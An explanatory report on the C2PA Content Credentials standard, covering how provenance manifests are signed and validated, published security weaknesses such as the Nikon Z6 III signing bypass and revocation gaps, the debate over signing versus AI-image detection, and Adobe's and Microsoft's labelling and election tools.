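# The case by Adobe, Microsoft and the C2PA coalition that Content Credentials can work

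## What Content Credentials are and who is behind them

Content Credentials are signed records attached to images, video, audio and documents. They show where a file came from and how people or software have changed it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, writes the technical standard for them. Adobe, Microsoft and four partners founded the coalition in 2021. They argue that such records give people online a sounder basis for trust than detectors, which are programs that estimate whether AI made a picture.

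Content Credentials record a file's provenance, meaning its origin and editing history. They don't establish whether the content is true, because a file with a flawless history can still show something that never happened.

### How a credential is made and checked

Camera apps, editing programs and AI image generators can all make a credential if their vendors have built in the standard. The program first gathers statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions. These typically give the camera model, the time and place of capture, a thumbnail, or a list of actions such as cropping. According to a white paper from C2PA's technical working group (C2PA, 2025), a credential must include two assertions, the list of actions and the hard binding.

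The hard binding is a cryptographic hash, a short string of digits computed from the file's bytes with a public formula. Changing one byte changes the string, and finding another file with the same string is practically impossible. Because the record normally sits inside the file it describes, the calculation leaves out the record's own bytes.

Next the program writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs the claim with a private key. Changing an assertion changes its hash, so it no longer matches the claim, and then changing the claim to fit invalidates the signature. Only the holder of the private key can produce a new signature, but anybody can check the existing one with the matching public key, which comes in an accompanying certificate. The assertions, claim and signature together make up the manifest, which C2PA calls a "Content Credential" when addressing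 non-specialists.

The company that made the camera or software usually signs the Content Credentials, rather than the photographer. Naming a person requires a further assertion. The Creator Assertions Working Group, which writes extensions to the C2PA standard, gives the format for this in *Identity Assertion* (2024).

A validator is the software that checks a manifest and shows the result to a user. It verifies the signature, recomputes the file's hash, and checks where the certificate came from. The last check is needed because anyone can generate a key and a certificate, so a valid signature alone shows very little. The validator therefore keeps a trust list of certificate issuers whose signatures it accepts, much as a web browser does to decide whether to warn about a site. C2PA maintains an official list, but a validator may add other lists or let its user add some, so two validators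 can disagree about the same file.

In its specification C2PA grades manifests in three steps:

- A *Well-Formed* manifest follows the rules of the format.
- A *Valid* one also has a signature that verifies, from a certificate that was in force at the time and that its issuer has not revoked.
- A *Trusted* one is Valid, and its certificate leads back to an issuer on the trust list.

The file is tested separately and counts as a valid asset if its bytes still match the hard binding and its manifest is at least Valid. "Trusted" is a technical term about a certificate, so it can apply to a picture of anything.

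### One photograph in three versions

Suppose a reporter photographs a flooded street with a phone whose camera app signs its photos. (The example uses a phone because Google's Pixel camera app has passed C2PA's conformance tests, while no dedicated camera had as of mid-2026.) The app records that it created the image by digital capture, computes the hash and signs. When the newsroom opens the JPEG in a validator, all the checks succeed. C2PA gives each outcome a code, and the relevant codes in version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, are `claimSignature.validated`, `signingCredential.trusted` and `assertion.boxesHash.match`. The manifest is Trusted and the photograph is a valid asset.

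A picture editor now crops the photograph in software that supports the standard. The crop changes the bytes, so the phone's hash no longer matches. The software leaves the first manifest unchanged and adds a second one. It treats the original photograph as an "ingredient", validates it on import and stores the result. It then records the crop, computes a new hash over the cropped image and signs the new manifest with its vendor's key. A validator that opens the cropped file again reports a Trusted manifest and a matching hash, but the signer is now the maker of the editing software. Below that, the validator can show the phone's manifest as an earlier stage.

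The validator can still verify the phone's signature, but it cannot recompute the phone's hash, because the uncropped pixels are usually no longer in the file. The viewer therefore depends on the editing software's record that the original passed its checks when it was imported. C2PA acknowledges this in its explainer of the technology, but a casual user would probably miss it. The viewer also depends on the software for the statement that the only change was a crop.

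Then a stranger downloads the picture, paints out a rescue boat and saves the file in a program that leaves the manifests in place but doesn't add a new signature. The signature on the claim still verifies because nobody has changed the claim, and the signer is still on the list. But the hash of the altered image differs from the signed one, so the validator reports `assertion.boxesHash.mismatch` and the photograph is no longer a valid asset. The open-source library that many developers use reduces these checks to a single result, which Docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState* lists as Invalid, Valid or Trusted. A file that fails its integrity check is Invalid.

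The mismatch does not show what changed, who changed it or why. A website that re-compressed the picture to save bandwidth and left the manifest in would trigger the same code as a stranger who painted over the picture.

The stranger could also have deleted the manifests, leaving the validator with nothing to report, or signed the doctored picture with a home-made certificate, producing a signature that verifies along with the code `signingCredential.untrusted`. A more awkward case arises if the stranger opens the doctored picture in a reputable program that signs what it saves. That program has to validate the incoming file and keep the result, so the failed hash check stays in the history for anyone who opens it. If the stranger removed the manifests first, however, the history begins with an ingredient of unknown provenance, under a new and valid signature. C2PA holds that whoever signs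 the new credential implicitly vouches for the unrecorded edits that came before. That is reasonable to ask of a news agency that checks its pictures, but much less reasonable to ask of a software vendor whose program automatically signs files for millions of customers without anyone at the company seeing them.

### What a valid credential establishes

A credential that passes every check establishes which certificate holder's key made the signature and that the protected bytes have not changed since. A signer may leave parts of a file unprotected by excluding them from the hash, but the validator must then report that it found extra exclusions.

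This process does not test whether the assertions are true, and the signer does not vouch for all of them. C2PA separates "created" assertions, which it attributes to the signer, from "gathered" ones, which the signing program received from somewhere else. A caption that a user types in is a gathered assertion, so the signature protects it from later tampering, but the signer has not vouched for what it says. Similarly, the hash may cover GPS coordinates in a photograph's ordinary metadata, but the signer becomes responsible for their accuracy only by copying them into a created assertion.

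Even when every assertion in a credential is true, the image may show a false scene. A phone that photographs hired actors or a screen showing an AI-generated flood will accurately record that it captured an image at a certain time. C2PA says that provenance information alone cannot tell anyone whether content is accurate or factual. The credential does give a reader a firm link to a signer, whose reputation the reader can weigh. If a newspaper has signed a picture, the reader can be confident that the newspaper issued it, but must still decide how far to believe the newspaper.

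C2PA uses "authentic" in a narrower sense than most people will assume when they see the word next to a news photograph. The coalition defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as untampered with, and its explainer describes a badge signalling that a file and its provenance are "authentic and intact".

A missing credential proves nothing. The scheme is voluntary, most existing pictures predate it, and many programs and platforms routinely discard the manifest. A validator returns the same result for a family snapshot from 2012 and a fabricated image whose generator never signed it. Asked whether people should distrust media without credentials, C2PA answers "Maybe", then adds that nobody should assume anything about a file's trustworthiness from its use of credentials alone, and that it does not intend to create a two-tier system. The "Maybe" is partly justified, because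 if nearly all honest photographs from some source carried credentials, a picture attributed to that source without one would deserve suspicion. But that inference only works when the source signs nearly everything, so it does not extend to the internet at large.

### Labelling AI output and certifying authentic media

The founders usually promote two uses of Content Credentials together. One is to label images that AI has made or altered. The other is to certify that a photograph or recording came from a camera or a named publisher and has not been altered since. C2PA's explainer has a single list of needs that includes both footage of police violence that might serve as evidence in court and a law requiring advertisers to disclose retouched bodies.

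Content Credentials for camera captures and for AI-generated files are technically nearly identical. The record of how a file was created has a field for the type of source, and C2PA's guidance for developers sets out the same required fields for both.

Labelling AI images and certifying photographs create opposite incentives. Someone who wants to pass off an AI image as a photograph gains by removing the label, which takes no skill. Labelling therefore works mainly for people who are not trying to deceive anyone and for platforms that want to mark AI images automatically. That may well be worth having, since a great deal of AI imagery confuses people unintentionally. With certification, an honest photographer wants to keep the credential, and a cheat has to obtain a false one by stealing a key, breaking into a signing device, or pointing an uncompromised camera at a screen.

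It follows that success in one use says little about the other. A very large number of labelled AI images would not show that a camera's signature can withstand a determined forger. Nor does a forged camera signature make AI labels useless, because there is seldom much reason to doubt a file that declares itself artificial. (There is sometimes a reason: a person embarrassed by a genuine recording might like to see an AI label on it.)

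### The CAI, Project Origin and C2PA

Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter founded the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in November 2019. Microsoft built a prototype for authenticating media the same year, then worked with the BBC on Project Origin, which focused on news. The two groups had overlapping plans and might have produced incompatible formats. In February 2021, Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft, the chip companies Arm and Intel, and the photo-verification firm Truepic founded C2PA to unify the technical work.

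The CAI and C2PA do different jobs, though people often confuse them. C2PA is the standards body, a project under the Joint Development Foundation, which is an affiliate of the Linux Foundation. It writes the specification and keeps the trust list. Since 2025 it has also run a conformance programme that requires makers of signing and validating products to show that they meet the specification and a set of security requirements. The CAI is a unit within Adobe that promotes adoption and publishes free software for reading and writing credentials. The US Department of Defense's *CSI Content Credentials*, guidance from January 2025 by the National Security Agency and its partners, likewise describes C2PA as developing the standards and the CAI as implementing them. The two are formally separate, but Adobe has had a role in both. When C2PA was founded, its chair came from Microsoft and the head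 of its technical working group from Adobe. Adobe also owns the trademark on the name "Content Credentials".

C2PA published version 1.0 of the specification in December 2021. Version 2.0, in January 2024, established the official trust list and removed statements about identified people from the core standard. Around its fifth anniversary, C2PA announced that version 2.3 brought credentials to live video. The current version is 2.5, dated 9 October 2026.

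The coalition has also sought to make Content Credentials an international standard, ISO 22144. In January 2025, ISO's *Authenticity of Information* listed the text as a draft in the enquiry phase, when national members examine it and vote. The draft is on ISO's fast track, and *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, a notice from the Association for Information Science and Technology, explains that a positive vote on that track leads to publication. In July 2026, the catalogue entry at Germany's standards institute, DIN's *Authenticity of information*, still listed only the January 2025 draft.

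## The argument that signing beats detection

Adobe and Microsoft have mostly argued for credentials by comparing them with detectors. Andy Parsons, who runs the CAI at Adobe, wrote in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office that "detection is not the answer". He argued that detectors misclassify too many files for the public to rely on them, and that a label on a lie tends to arrive after millions of people have seen it. Dana Rao, then Adobe's general counsel, told Fortune (2023) that the arms race against bad actors was "frankly, insoluble", and that Adobe would instead help good actors prove their veracity.

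In *Together* (2024), Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, compared a credential to a wax seal on the back of an envelope. Andrew Jenks, Microsoft's director of media provenance and then C2PA's chair, told Vanessa Ho that credentials were "an important layer of transparency" in *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*, a company feature from October 2024. He thought people might grow more sceptical of material without them.

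Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. The makers of generators and the makers of detectors are in a race that neither side will finally win.
2. Even a good detector makes too many mistakes when it checks millions of files.
3. Nobody can forge a signature without the private key.
4. Honest publishers can therefore prove which files are theirs, whatever the forgers do.

Nobody at either company makes the argument in quite this way, and Microsoft's people are more guarded than Adobe's. Horvitz wrote in the same post that no single solution exists and that provenance and watermarks are "not impervious to manipulation". *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study from January 2026 that he and Jenks wrote with ten others, concedes much of what critics had been saying.

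### The race between generators and detectors

A detector learns the statistical traces that generators leave in their output. New generators leave different traces, so the detector's makers have to keep retraining it. Attackers can also study a detector's results and adjust an image until it passes. Young and colleagues cite research in which such attacks often left some detectors catching less than 70% of deepfakes, and in some cases less than 30%.

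But detection can still be useful even if the race between attackers and defenders never ends. Spam filters have been in such a race for decades, and people still use email. In Microsoft's own experiments, attackers who could not see inside a detector fooled it 41% of the time, but only 2% of the time after the team had trained it on adversarial images. The team expects this training to stop the less sophisticated attackers, which would not end the race. Signing also involves a race, between people who break into cameras and people who patch them.

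The better reply is that letting anyone check a signature doesn't help forgers. A detector gets weaker as outsiders learn how it works, so Young and colleagues would offer Microsoft's only to trusted partners, with a limit on queries and no confidence scores. A newspaper's readers can check a signature themselves, but they have to take the operator's word for what a detector finds.

There would be another reason to prefer provenance even if detectors were perfect. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic material, partly because phones and editing programs now apply AI touch-ups that users may not notice. A perfect detector would flag all of it, but a record of edits can distinguish a smoothed sky from a swapped face if the software recorded the edits accurately.

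### Errors at scale

Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's detectors could be around 95% accurate on images and videos from known generators when nobody has tried to fool the detector. Images that AI has only partly altered are harder to detect. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors had a precision (the share of flags that are correct) below 70% on difficult test sets.

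Whether a 95% accurate detector is good enough depends on how common synthetic images are. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 images, 1% of them synthetic, with a detector that flags 95% of synthetic images (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of genuine ones (its specificity). It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic images, but also 5% of the 990,000 genuine ones, or 49,500. Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged images, about 16%, are synthetic.

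All of these rates are assumptions. Young and colleagues do not split their accuracy figure between the two kinds of error, and the 1% is only an illustration. In general, if *p* is the share of synthetic images, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of flags that are right is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)). With *s* and *c* both at 95%, the result swings widely with *p*:

| Synthetic share | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Unflagged images that are synthetic |
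|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% | 5% |

Young and colleagues expect synthetic media to outnumber authentic media eventually. If they are right, the problem of false alarms largely goes away, which weakens the founders' case against detection. An operator can also demand stronger evidence before flagging anything. If 1% of a million images were synthetic, a stricter setting that caught half of them and wrongly flagged one genuine image in 1,000 would produce 5,990 flags, of which 5,000 would be correct. A platform that sends flagged files to human reviewers can also tolerate more false alarms than one that displays the result as a public badge. Parsons's complaint that detection comes too late applies more to fact-checkers than to software, since a platform can run a detector at upload, before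 anyone sees the post.

The opposite error grows as fakes become common. In the bottom row, one in twenty of the images that pass is synthetic. Young and colleagues worry about these misses in particular. They describe a paradox in which people believe a detector more as it performs better, so the fakes it does miss deceive them most thoroughly. Journalists will look for other evidence if they know a tool is mediocre, but may not if they have seen it succeed a hundred times.

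The paradox is that people trust a detector more as it improves, so each remaining error does more harm. Better detectors would do more harm overall only if trust rose faster than errors fell, which the paradox doesn't show. The paradox also applies to credentials. People have more reason to believe a cryptographic check than a statistical guess, so a fake with a valid signature should do more harm than a fake that a detector missed.

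Comparing error rates also makes signing look better than it is, because it leaves out coverage. A detector gives an answer for every file, even if the answer is poor, while a validator can't report anything about an unsigned file. Young and colleagues expect this result for most files until credentials become more common.

### Whether anyone can forge a signature

Nobody has broken the mathematics behind the signatures. The trouble is that a forger may not need the key.

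In late August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. About a week later, photographer Adam Horshack had made it sign a picture taken by a different camera. He used its multiple-exposure mode to blend a new shot with an image already on the memory card, and the camera signed the result as its own capture. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the picture passed the CAI's online verification tool. Within weeks, Horshack also had a signature on an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. He never extracted Nikon's key, since the camera used it to sign the images he supplied.

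Nikon suspended the service, apologised to registered users by email in mid-September, and told them that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Suspending the service wasn't enough, because cameras that already held a certificate could keep signing if their owners didn't sync them with Nikon's cloud. By 22 September, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon had revoked the certificates, and Horshack's images failed when he forced a validator to check for revocation, but the available validators didn't check by default. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one open-source validator to change the default. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that Nikon's service was still off a year later.

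The gap in the validators was part of a larger problem. In April 2026, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues published *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a security analysis of the whole system. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one is at the National Security Agency. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and an early version of C2PA's conformance programme. They also carried out the first formal-methods analysis of the core protocols, in which they described the exchange between signer, timestamp service and validator mathematically and worked out what an attacker could make each party accept.

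They tested C2PA against five goals and concluded that it meets none of them. Two are C2PA's own goals, which require a validator to detect tampering with the credential and changes to the protected parts of the file. The team added three that it considers essential: signer and validator should agree on the timestamp, validators using the same specification and trust list should agree with each other, and a change to any part of the file should be detectable.

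The finding on revocation carries most of that verdict. A certificate issuer revokes a certificate when someone has compromised the key, but the specification leaves it to each validator whether to check. C2PA made the check optional for privacy, and allows only a method in which the validator asks about one certificate at a time. In a summary of the work, Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a whole list of revoked certificates, which C2PA forbids, would protect privacy better. Their example is Horshack's AI image: Adobe's Inspect tool still reported its signature as valid, another conforming validator called it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. (They date Nikon's revocation to November 2025 and the test to more than six months later, which cannot be right in a paper dated 23 April 2026. PetaPixel's September date fits.)

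Their other findings vary in seriousness:

- An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An honest timestamp service certifies only the present moment, so the likeliest abuse is presumably to make an old picture look newly signed.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS location outside the protected part of the file. The team changed the location, and a conforming validator displayed the false one without complaint.
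- Validators contradicted each other about whether the same image was valid, and sometimes about whether AI had made it.
- An image from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

The everyday risk is smaller than "none of the five" suggests, because exploiting the revocation gap requires a compromised certificate or a misbehaving device, and most signers presumably have neither. Still, a signature should hold against the rare attacker who goes to that trouble. Most of the remedies, such as making revocation checks compulsory, are changes to policy and engineering that need no new cryptography. Golaszewski and colleagues call C2PA promising but would not yet rely on it for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They report that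 the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. Revocation checks were still optional in 2.4.

Young and colleagues at Microsoft raise a similar concern. A company that generates and signs an image in its own data centre can guard the whole process, but the owner of a PC has administrator's rights and can alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Hardware can stop the owner from copying the signing key but does much less to stop the wrong program from using it. A conventional offline camera has a similar weakness, and they conclude that it cannot give high-confidence results without a secure enclave, an isolated part of the hardware that protects the signing process. Phones are easier to secure because Android and iOS can report whether the expected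 program is running unmodified.

Signing is most secure for AI images from a cloud service, where a forger usually has little to gain from faking a signature. It is least secure for ordinary cameras, even though a forged signature would be most useful there.

In response, C2PA's conformance programme has, since version 2.3, defined security levels for signing certificates, so that a validator can distinguish a well-protected device from a program on somebody's laptop. When Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026, some levels were still to come and C2PA had no guidance on how to show them to users. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme relied largely on what vendors reported about their own products, without examining source code or testing functions, and that it set no security requirements for validators.

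Some manufacturers have gone further on their own. Apple (2026) argues that C2PA-style credentials, which a device attaches after capture, can be compromised anywhere in the editing chain without viewers being able to tell. In the iPhone 18 Pro's Reference Image mode, the sensor itself signs the raw pixels before the operating system receives them, and Apple can later revoke fraudulent images. That should rule out Horshack's kind of attack, but sensor signing alone doesn't address photographs of a screen. Apple also runs a fraud analysis, but Sam Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, points out that the company doesn't specify whether it looks for photographed screens. Sony claims in *Camera Authenticity Solution* that its cameras' 3D verification can tell a real subject from a flat image on a display.

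### What an honest publisher can prove

Suppose the keys are safe and the validators do their job. A newspaper can then prove that it issued a photograph, but it cannot control what other people do with copies. Young and colleagues describe what they call reversal attacks, which exploit this. Someone takes a genuine photograph and has an AI tool make a trivial change to it. The tool signs the result with a credential that accurately records the use of AI. If a platform reduces that credential to an "AI" label, a real event looks invented, although every statement in the manifest is true. (Unwanted AI labels on lightly retouched Photoshop pictures come about in much the same way, without an attacker.)

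Microsoft proposes to remedy this by showing where the edit lies, if possible beside a thumbnail of the original. A viewer who sees that AI changed only a patch of pavement can disregard the label. This should work for people who look, but someone scrolling past will see the label and little else. Platforms would also have to preserve the details of the edit, and Young and colleagues admit that showing full details in a feed may not be practical. They leave in-depth studies of how users interpret such displays to later work.

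An attacker can also do the reverse by stripping the marks from an AI image and signing it as a camera capture with a stolen certificate. A validator can catch this if someone has reported the theft and the validator's trust list is up to date.

Even without theft, a signer can mislead by leaving something out. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 images, put an invisible watermark in each to mark it as AI-made, and then signed them with manifests that mentioned only an edit in a photo program. The signatures verified and the watermarks were readable, so each image carried two valid signals that contradicted each other. A check that read both together classified all 3,500 test files correctly. The experiment shows that a validator which ignores the watermark can miss evidence in the picture. It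 doesn't show that a reputable vendor's product would sign such a manifest, because the team used a home-made certificate, which a validator with a trust list would report as untrusted.

Someone can discredit a real photograph by feeding it to a generator, obtaining a near-copy, and citing a detector's correct verdict that the copy is AI-generated. Young and colleagues hold that only a signature on the original gives trustworthy protection against such claims. This is probably the strongest argument for signing, because a newspaper whose photograph is challenged this way can produce the signed file instead of relying on a detector's estimate of the probability that the picture is real. The date on the signed file is, for now, one of its weaker parts.

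Signing only helps people who were able to sign. If Jenks is right that the public will become more sceptical of unsigned material, people will also be more likely to doubt unsigned footage from witnesses who filmed an atrocity with whatever phone they had. Young and colleagues raise this case themselves and suggest that investigators would then need other contextual or forensic evidence.

### Where Microsoft keeps its detectors

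Parsons's claim that "detection is not the answer" goes further than Microsoft's current position. Young and colleagues expect states and organised criminals to be able to remove or undermine every kind of provenance mark, and they point out that malicious files from open-source models will not carry any. They call detectors the "main line of defense" for such models, and a last resort for other files that have escaped signing, watermarking and fingerprinting. They would give these tools to forensic experts who know how detectors fail.

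Apple's design combines signing and detection even for signed files. Gregory describes its fraud analysis as an AI model that scores how closely the raw data resemble what an Apple sensor would produce. If a camera's pictures differ too much from that, Apple can revoke all of them. Apple keeps the model's workings private for the same reason that Microsoft would restrict access to its detectors.

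Signing is better than detection at identifying who issued a file, but it doesn't replace detection. If a publisher signed the file with a well-protected key and the validator checks for revocation, the signature identifies the issuer with a certainty no detector can offer. But if a stranger makes a fake with an open model and posts it unsigned, a validator has nothing to check, and fallible detectors and human investigators are still the main ways to find out that it is fake.

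## What Adobe and Microsoft built: Firefly, Bing Image Creator and the 2024 election tools

Adobe and Microsoft have built products that use the standard both to label AI output and to certify authentic media. Adobe's Firefly and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator sign the pictures they generate, while Microsoft's Content Integrity tools let campaigns and newsrooms sign their own material. Photoshop combines the two uses in the same file, which one of the CAI's founders has found difficult.

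### Firefly's automatic credentials

Adobe introduced Firefly, its family of generative models, in March 2023. A year later, Adobe (2024) told the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with a framework for responsible synthetic media, that people had generated nearly 6 billion assets with Firefly.

Adobe automatically attaches Content Credentials to any asset whose pixels all come from Firefly, such as a picture made from a text prompt. It was doing this before it brought compulsory labels to its other apps in August 2026. Adobe's *Content Credentials overview*, last updated that April, already describes automatic credentials for Firefly and its APIs.

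The credential lists Adobe Inc. as the issuer, along with the date, the app, the AI tool and the actions taken. For Firefly, Adobe lists only two possible actions, "Created" and "Other edits". Pictures from the text-to-image feature on the Firefly website also get a thumbnail. Adobe adds no other details unless the user has opted in, so the credential leaves out the user's name and the prompt. This is about enough for a label, since most viewers only want to know whether a picture is synthetic, but it wouldn't help anyone trace the person who made a malicious one.

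The credential is stored in the file, and Adobe may keep a second copy in a public cloud store. If the file loses its credential, anyone can upload the picture to Adobe's Inspect tool to recover the cloud copy. People who sign their own photographs in Lightroom, Adobe's program for organising and developing photos, can store the credential in the file, the cloud or both. Adobe warns them that the cloud is less private, because a credential stored there may appear when someone searches for similar pictures.

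### The compulsory labels of August 2026

The rule covered only wholly generated assets, but photographers mostly use generative AI to change part of a picture. Photoshop seems to have marked some of those edits anyway. In *Meta tags images as "Made with AI" if You Use Gen Fill*, SK321 (2024) complained on Adobe's forum that Instagram was labelling photographs after small edits with Generative Fill, a Photoshop tool that fills a selected area with synthetic pixels. The user had extended backgrounds to fit Instagram's format and removed blemishes, and blamed the labels on metadata that Photoshop had added.

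In August 2026 Adobe made such marking a general rule, with a rollout across Creative Cloud, Document Cloud, Firefly and its marketing software that is described in *Generative AI content transparency*. Whenever a qualifying generative tool creates or changes an image, video, audio file or text, the app writes C2PA metadata into the result. This includes tools that run supported models from other companies. Users cannot turn the labels off, which Adobe's labelling FAQ attributes to new transparency laws in California and the EU.

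Adobe puts no visible mark on the picture and leaves social networks and search engines to decide what to show their users. Files made before the rollout don't get a label. When somebody combines several pictures, the new file gets its own record and keeps the histories of the originals.

Adobe's users can now meet three kinds of record:

| | Firefly credential | Compulsory AI label | Optional credentials |
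|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Assets that Firefly generated entirely | Anything that a qualifying generative tool made or changed | Whatever the user chooses to sign |
| Contents | Issuer, date, app, AI tool, broad actions, sometimes a thumbnail | App, model, "generated" or "modified", date and time, identifier | Verified name, social media accounts, overview of edits |
| Who switches it on | Adobe | Adobe, with no way to turn it off | The user |

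A photographer who leaves the optional credentials off still gets the AI label, but without the overview of edits that might show how much AI contributed. According to the anoni.net community's *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026), a Lightroom user complained about this, and a moderator on Adobe's forum replied that the design was intentional.

Keeping the fuller record also takes extra steps that few people on a deadline will follow. As of August 2026, Lightroom's "Edit in Photoshop" command didn't support credentials. Adobe told photographers to export the picture from Lightroom, open it in Photoshop, turn credentials on, export it again and import the result back into Lightroom.

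### The New York Times and Photoshop 2027

On 24 November 2026, The Verge reported that The New York Times, a co-founder of the CAI, had told freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 (version 28.0.0 and later updates) on its assignments. Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) quotes the Times's warning that photographers may not notice when the new features use AI, and that the files may then carry metadata labelling the pictures as AI-generated. Adobe had not answered The Verge's questions when the report came out.

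*Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Meaghan Looram, who directs photography at the Times, sent the email with Josh Haner, a deputy in the photo department. They named no particular feature. The ban is a precaution, since nobody has identified a Times photograph that Photoshop altered or mislabelled.

Some of what the email describes is a problem with the editing software that the label helps with. The Times forbids generative AI in news photographs. If a tool generates pixels without the photographer noticing, the photographer has still broken the rule, and a picture editor should want a label that accurately records this. Brinsa gives the example of Photoshop's Remove tool, which the email doesn't mention. Since October 2024, the tool has had an Auto mode that determines for each area whether to use generative AI. Adobe could reduce this problem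 by warning users before the edit, but when Brinsa tested Photoshop 2027, the warning appeared only at export.

The other worry is that readers will mistake a photograph for a fabrication. Adobe's label distinguishes files that AI generated from files that AI modified, so a retouched news photograph should carry the "modified" value. But erasing a speck of dust and painting in a crowd are both modifications, and the fields that Adobe lists for the compulsory label don't include the size, place or purpose of the edit.

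Meta's experience suggests that a platform can do little with the distinction between AI-edited and AI-generated images. Brinsa recounts that in 2024 Meta put the label "Made with AI" on photographs that people had only retouched. After photographers complained, it renamed the label "AI info" in July. In September it moved the label into a menu on posts it detected as AI-edited, but kept it visible on those it detected as AI-generated. This made the label less prominent on retouched photographs, but it would do the same for a photograph to which someone had added a weapon with AI, because that is also an edit. To treat the two differently, a platform would need to know what changed, which is why Young and colleagues want to show viewers which part of an image was edited.

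It is also unclear what triggers Adobe's label. Adobe says only generative tools do, not traditional AI features, but The Verge warned that even older options such as automated selection might now count as AI. Either The Verge was too cautious or the apps don't always follow Adobe's rule.

Some users suspect the apps are at fault. ahweber (2026), in *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports, regardless of AI usage*, reported that every export carried a record of Firefly, even when no AI was used. Another forum member replied that a couple of tools have an option to use Firefly, and that leaving it on would explain the record. Brinsa found an expert on the forum who said that Photoshop adds the record even if the user has deleted the AI content. If that is right, a photograph with no synthetic pixels left would still count as AI-modified. These are individual accounts, and a forgotten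 setting may explain some of them.

The ban will probably do less than the Times hopes. As Brinsa argues in its defence, it has the advantage that a photographer can check a version number in seconds but can't always recognise a generative tool. But Adobe started adding the labels in August, before it released Photoshop 2027, and *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* points out that generative tools in the 2026 version may add them too.

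A photographer who has updated also can't remove the label through the settings. After Brinsa used Generative Fill in Photoshop 2027, every JPEG, PNG and WebP export carried the AI record, even with both credential preferences set to "None". Only a BMP file did not contain it, because that format has nowhere to store the record.

The Times still supports provenance metadata, PetaPixel reports. In 2021 its research team built a prototype that tracked a news photograph from the camera through Photoshop to publication. But a newspaper that certifies its photographs needs readers to see the whole history, and a platform may reduce that history to an "AI" label.

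### Bing Image Creator and Microsoft's other generators

Microsoft announced Content Credentials for Bing Image Creator, its free image generator, in 2023. In a letter to Senator Mark Warner, apparently written in May 2024, the company said it added them to all images from Bing Image Creator, its graphics app Designer and its assistant Copilot. It said it did the same for images that businesses generate through Azure OpenAI, the cloud service that gives them access to OpenAI's models.

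Warner had also asked whether Microsoft's licence terms require other companies to attach credentials when they build its generators into their own products. Microsoft's answer does not mention licence terms. The omission matters most for Azure OpenAI, because the customer receives the signed image first and decides what the public gets.

He also asked whether Microsoft labels other people's content when its own classifiers or credible outside reports identify it as synthetic. Microsoft replied that LinkedIn, which it owns, had begun to label images and videos that already carried credentials. That service is narrower because it works only when a file arrives with its manifest.

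LinkedIn says it shows an icon on any image with credentials, but it may not do so consistently. When Brinsa posted two such images in 2026, a Firefly picture kept its icon, but a Photoshop export with an AI record showed the icon in the post editor and lost it when published. Two images are too few to establish a pattern, but the one that lost its icon was the edited picture, for which readers would most need the details.

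### The Content Integrity tools

Microsoft's election project began in November 2023 with *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections*. In it, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Teresa Hutson, then a corporate vice president, promised political campaigns a signing service called "Content Credentials as a Service". They called the credentials "watermarking", although they described signed metadata, and they promised a permanent record wherever the content was published. No signing service can guarantee such a record while websites discard the manifests that hold the metadata.

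Early in 2024, Microsoft and some 20 other companies announced the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI. It targets video, audio and images that falsify the appearance, voice or actions of candidates and election officials. Warner wrote to Microsoft in its capacity as a signatory.

By April the signing service had become a set of three tools, and US campaigns already had access. Microsoft's *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections* opened the private preview to parties and campaigns in the EU and to news organisations around the world. British parties could apply too, and Microsoft told Warner that election authorities had the same access. The preview was free through 2024. The tools were:

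- a private web application, called Content Integrity Certify, in which an organisation could add credentials to its own files;
- a private phone app, developed with Truepic, that signed photographs, video and audio as the phone captured them;
- a public website, called Content Integrity Check, where anyone could look for credentials in a file.

Files from the web application have a shorter history than files from the phone app. A campaign uploads finished material to the web application, and Microsoft acknowledges that viewers can see the editing history only from the moment the organisation adds credentials. If the campaign misleadingly cuts an opponent's speech before uploading it, the credential accurately shows that the campaign released the clip but does not record the cut. The phone app records the history from capture, which makes it much more useful for footage of an event.

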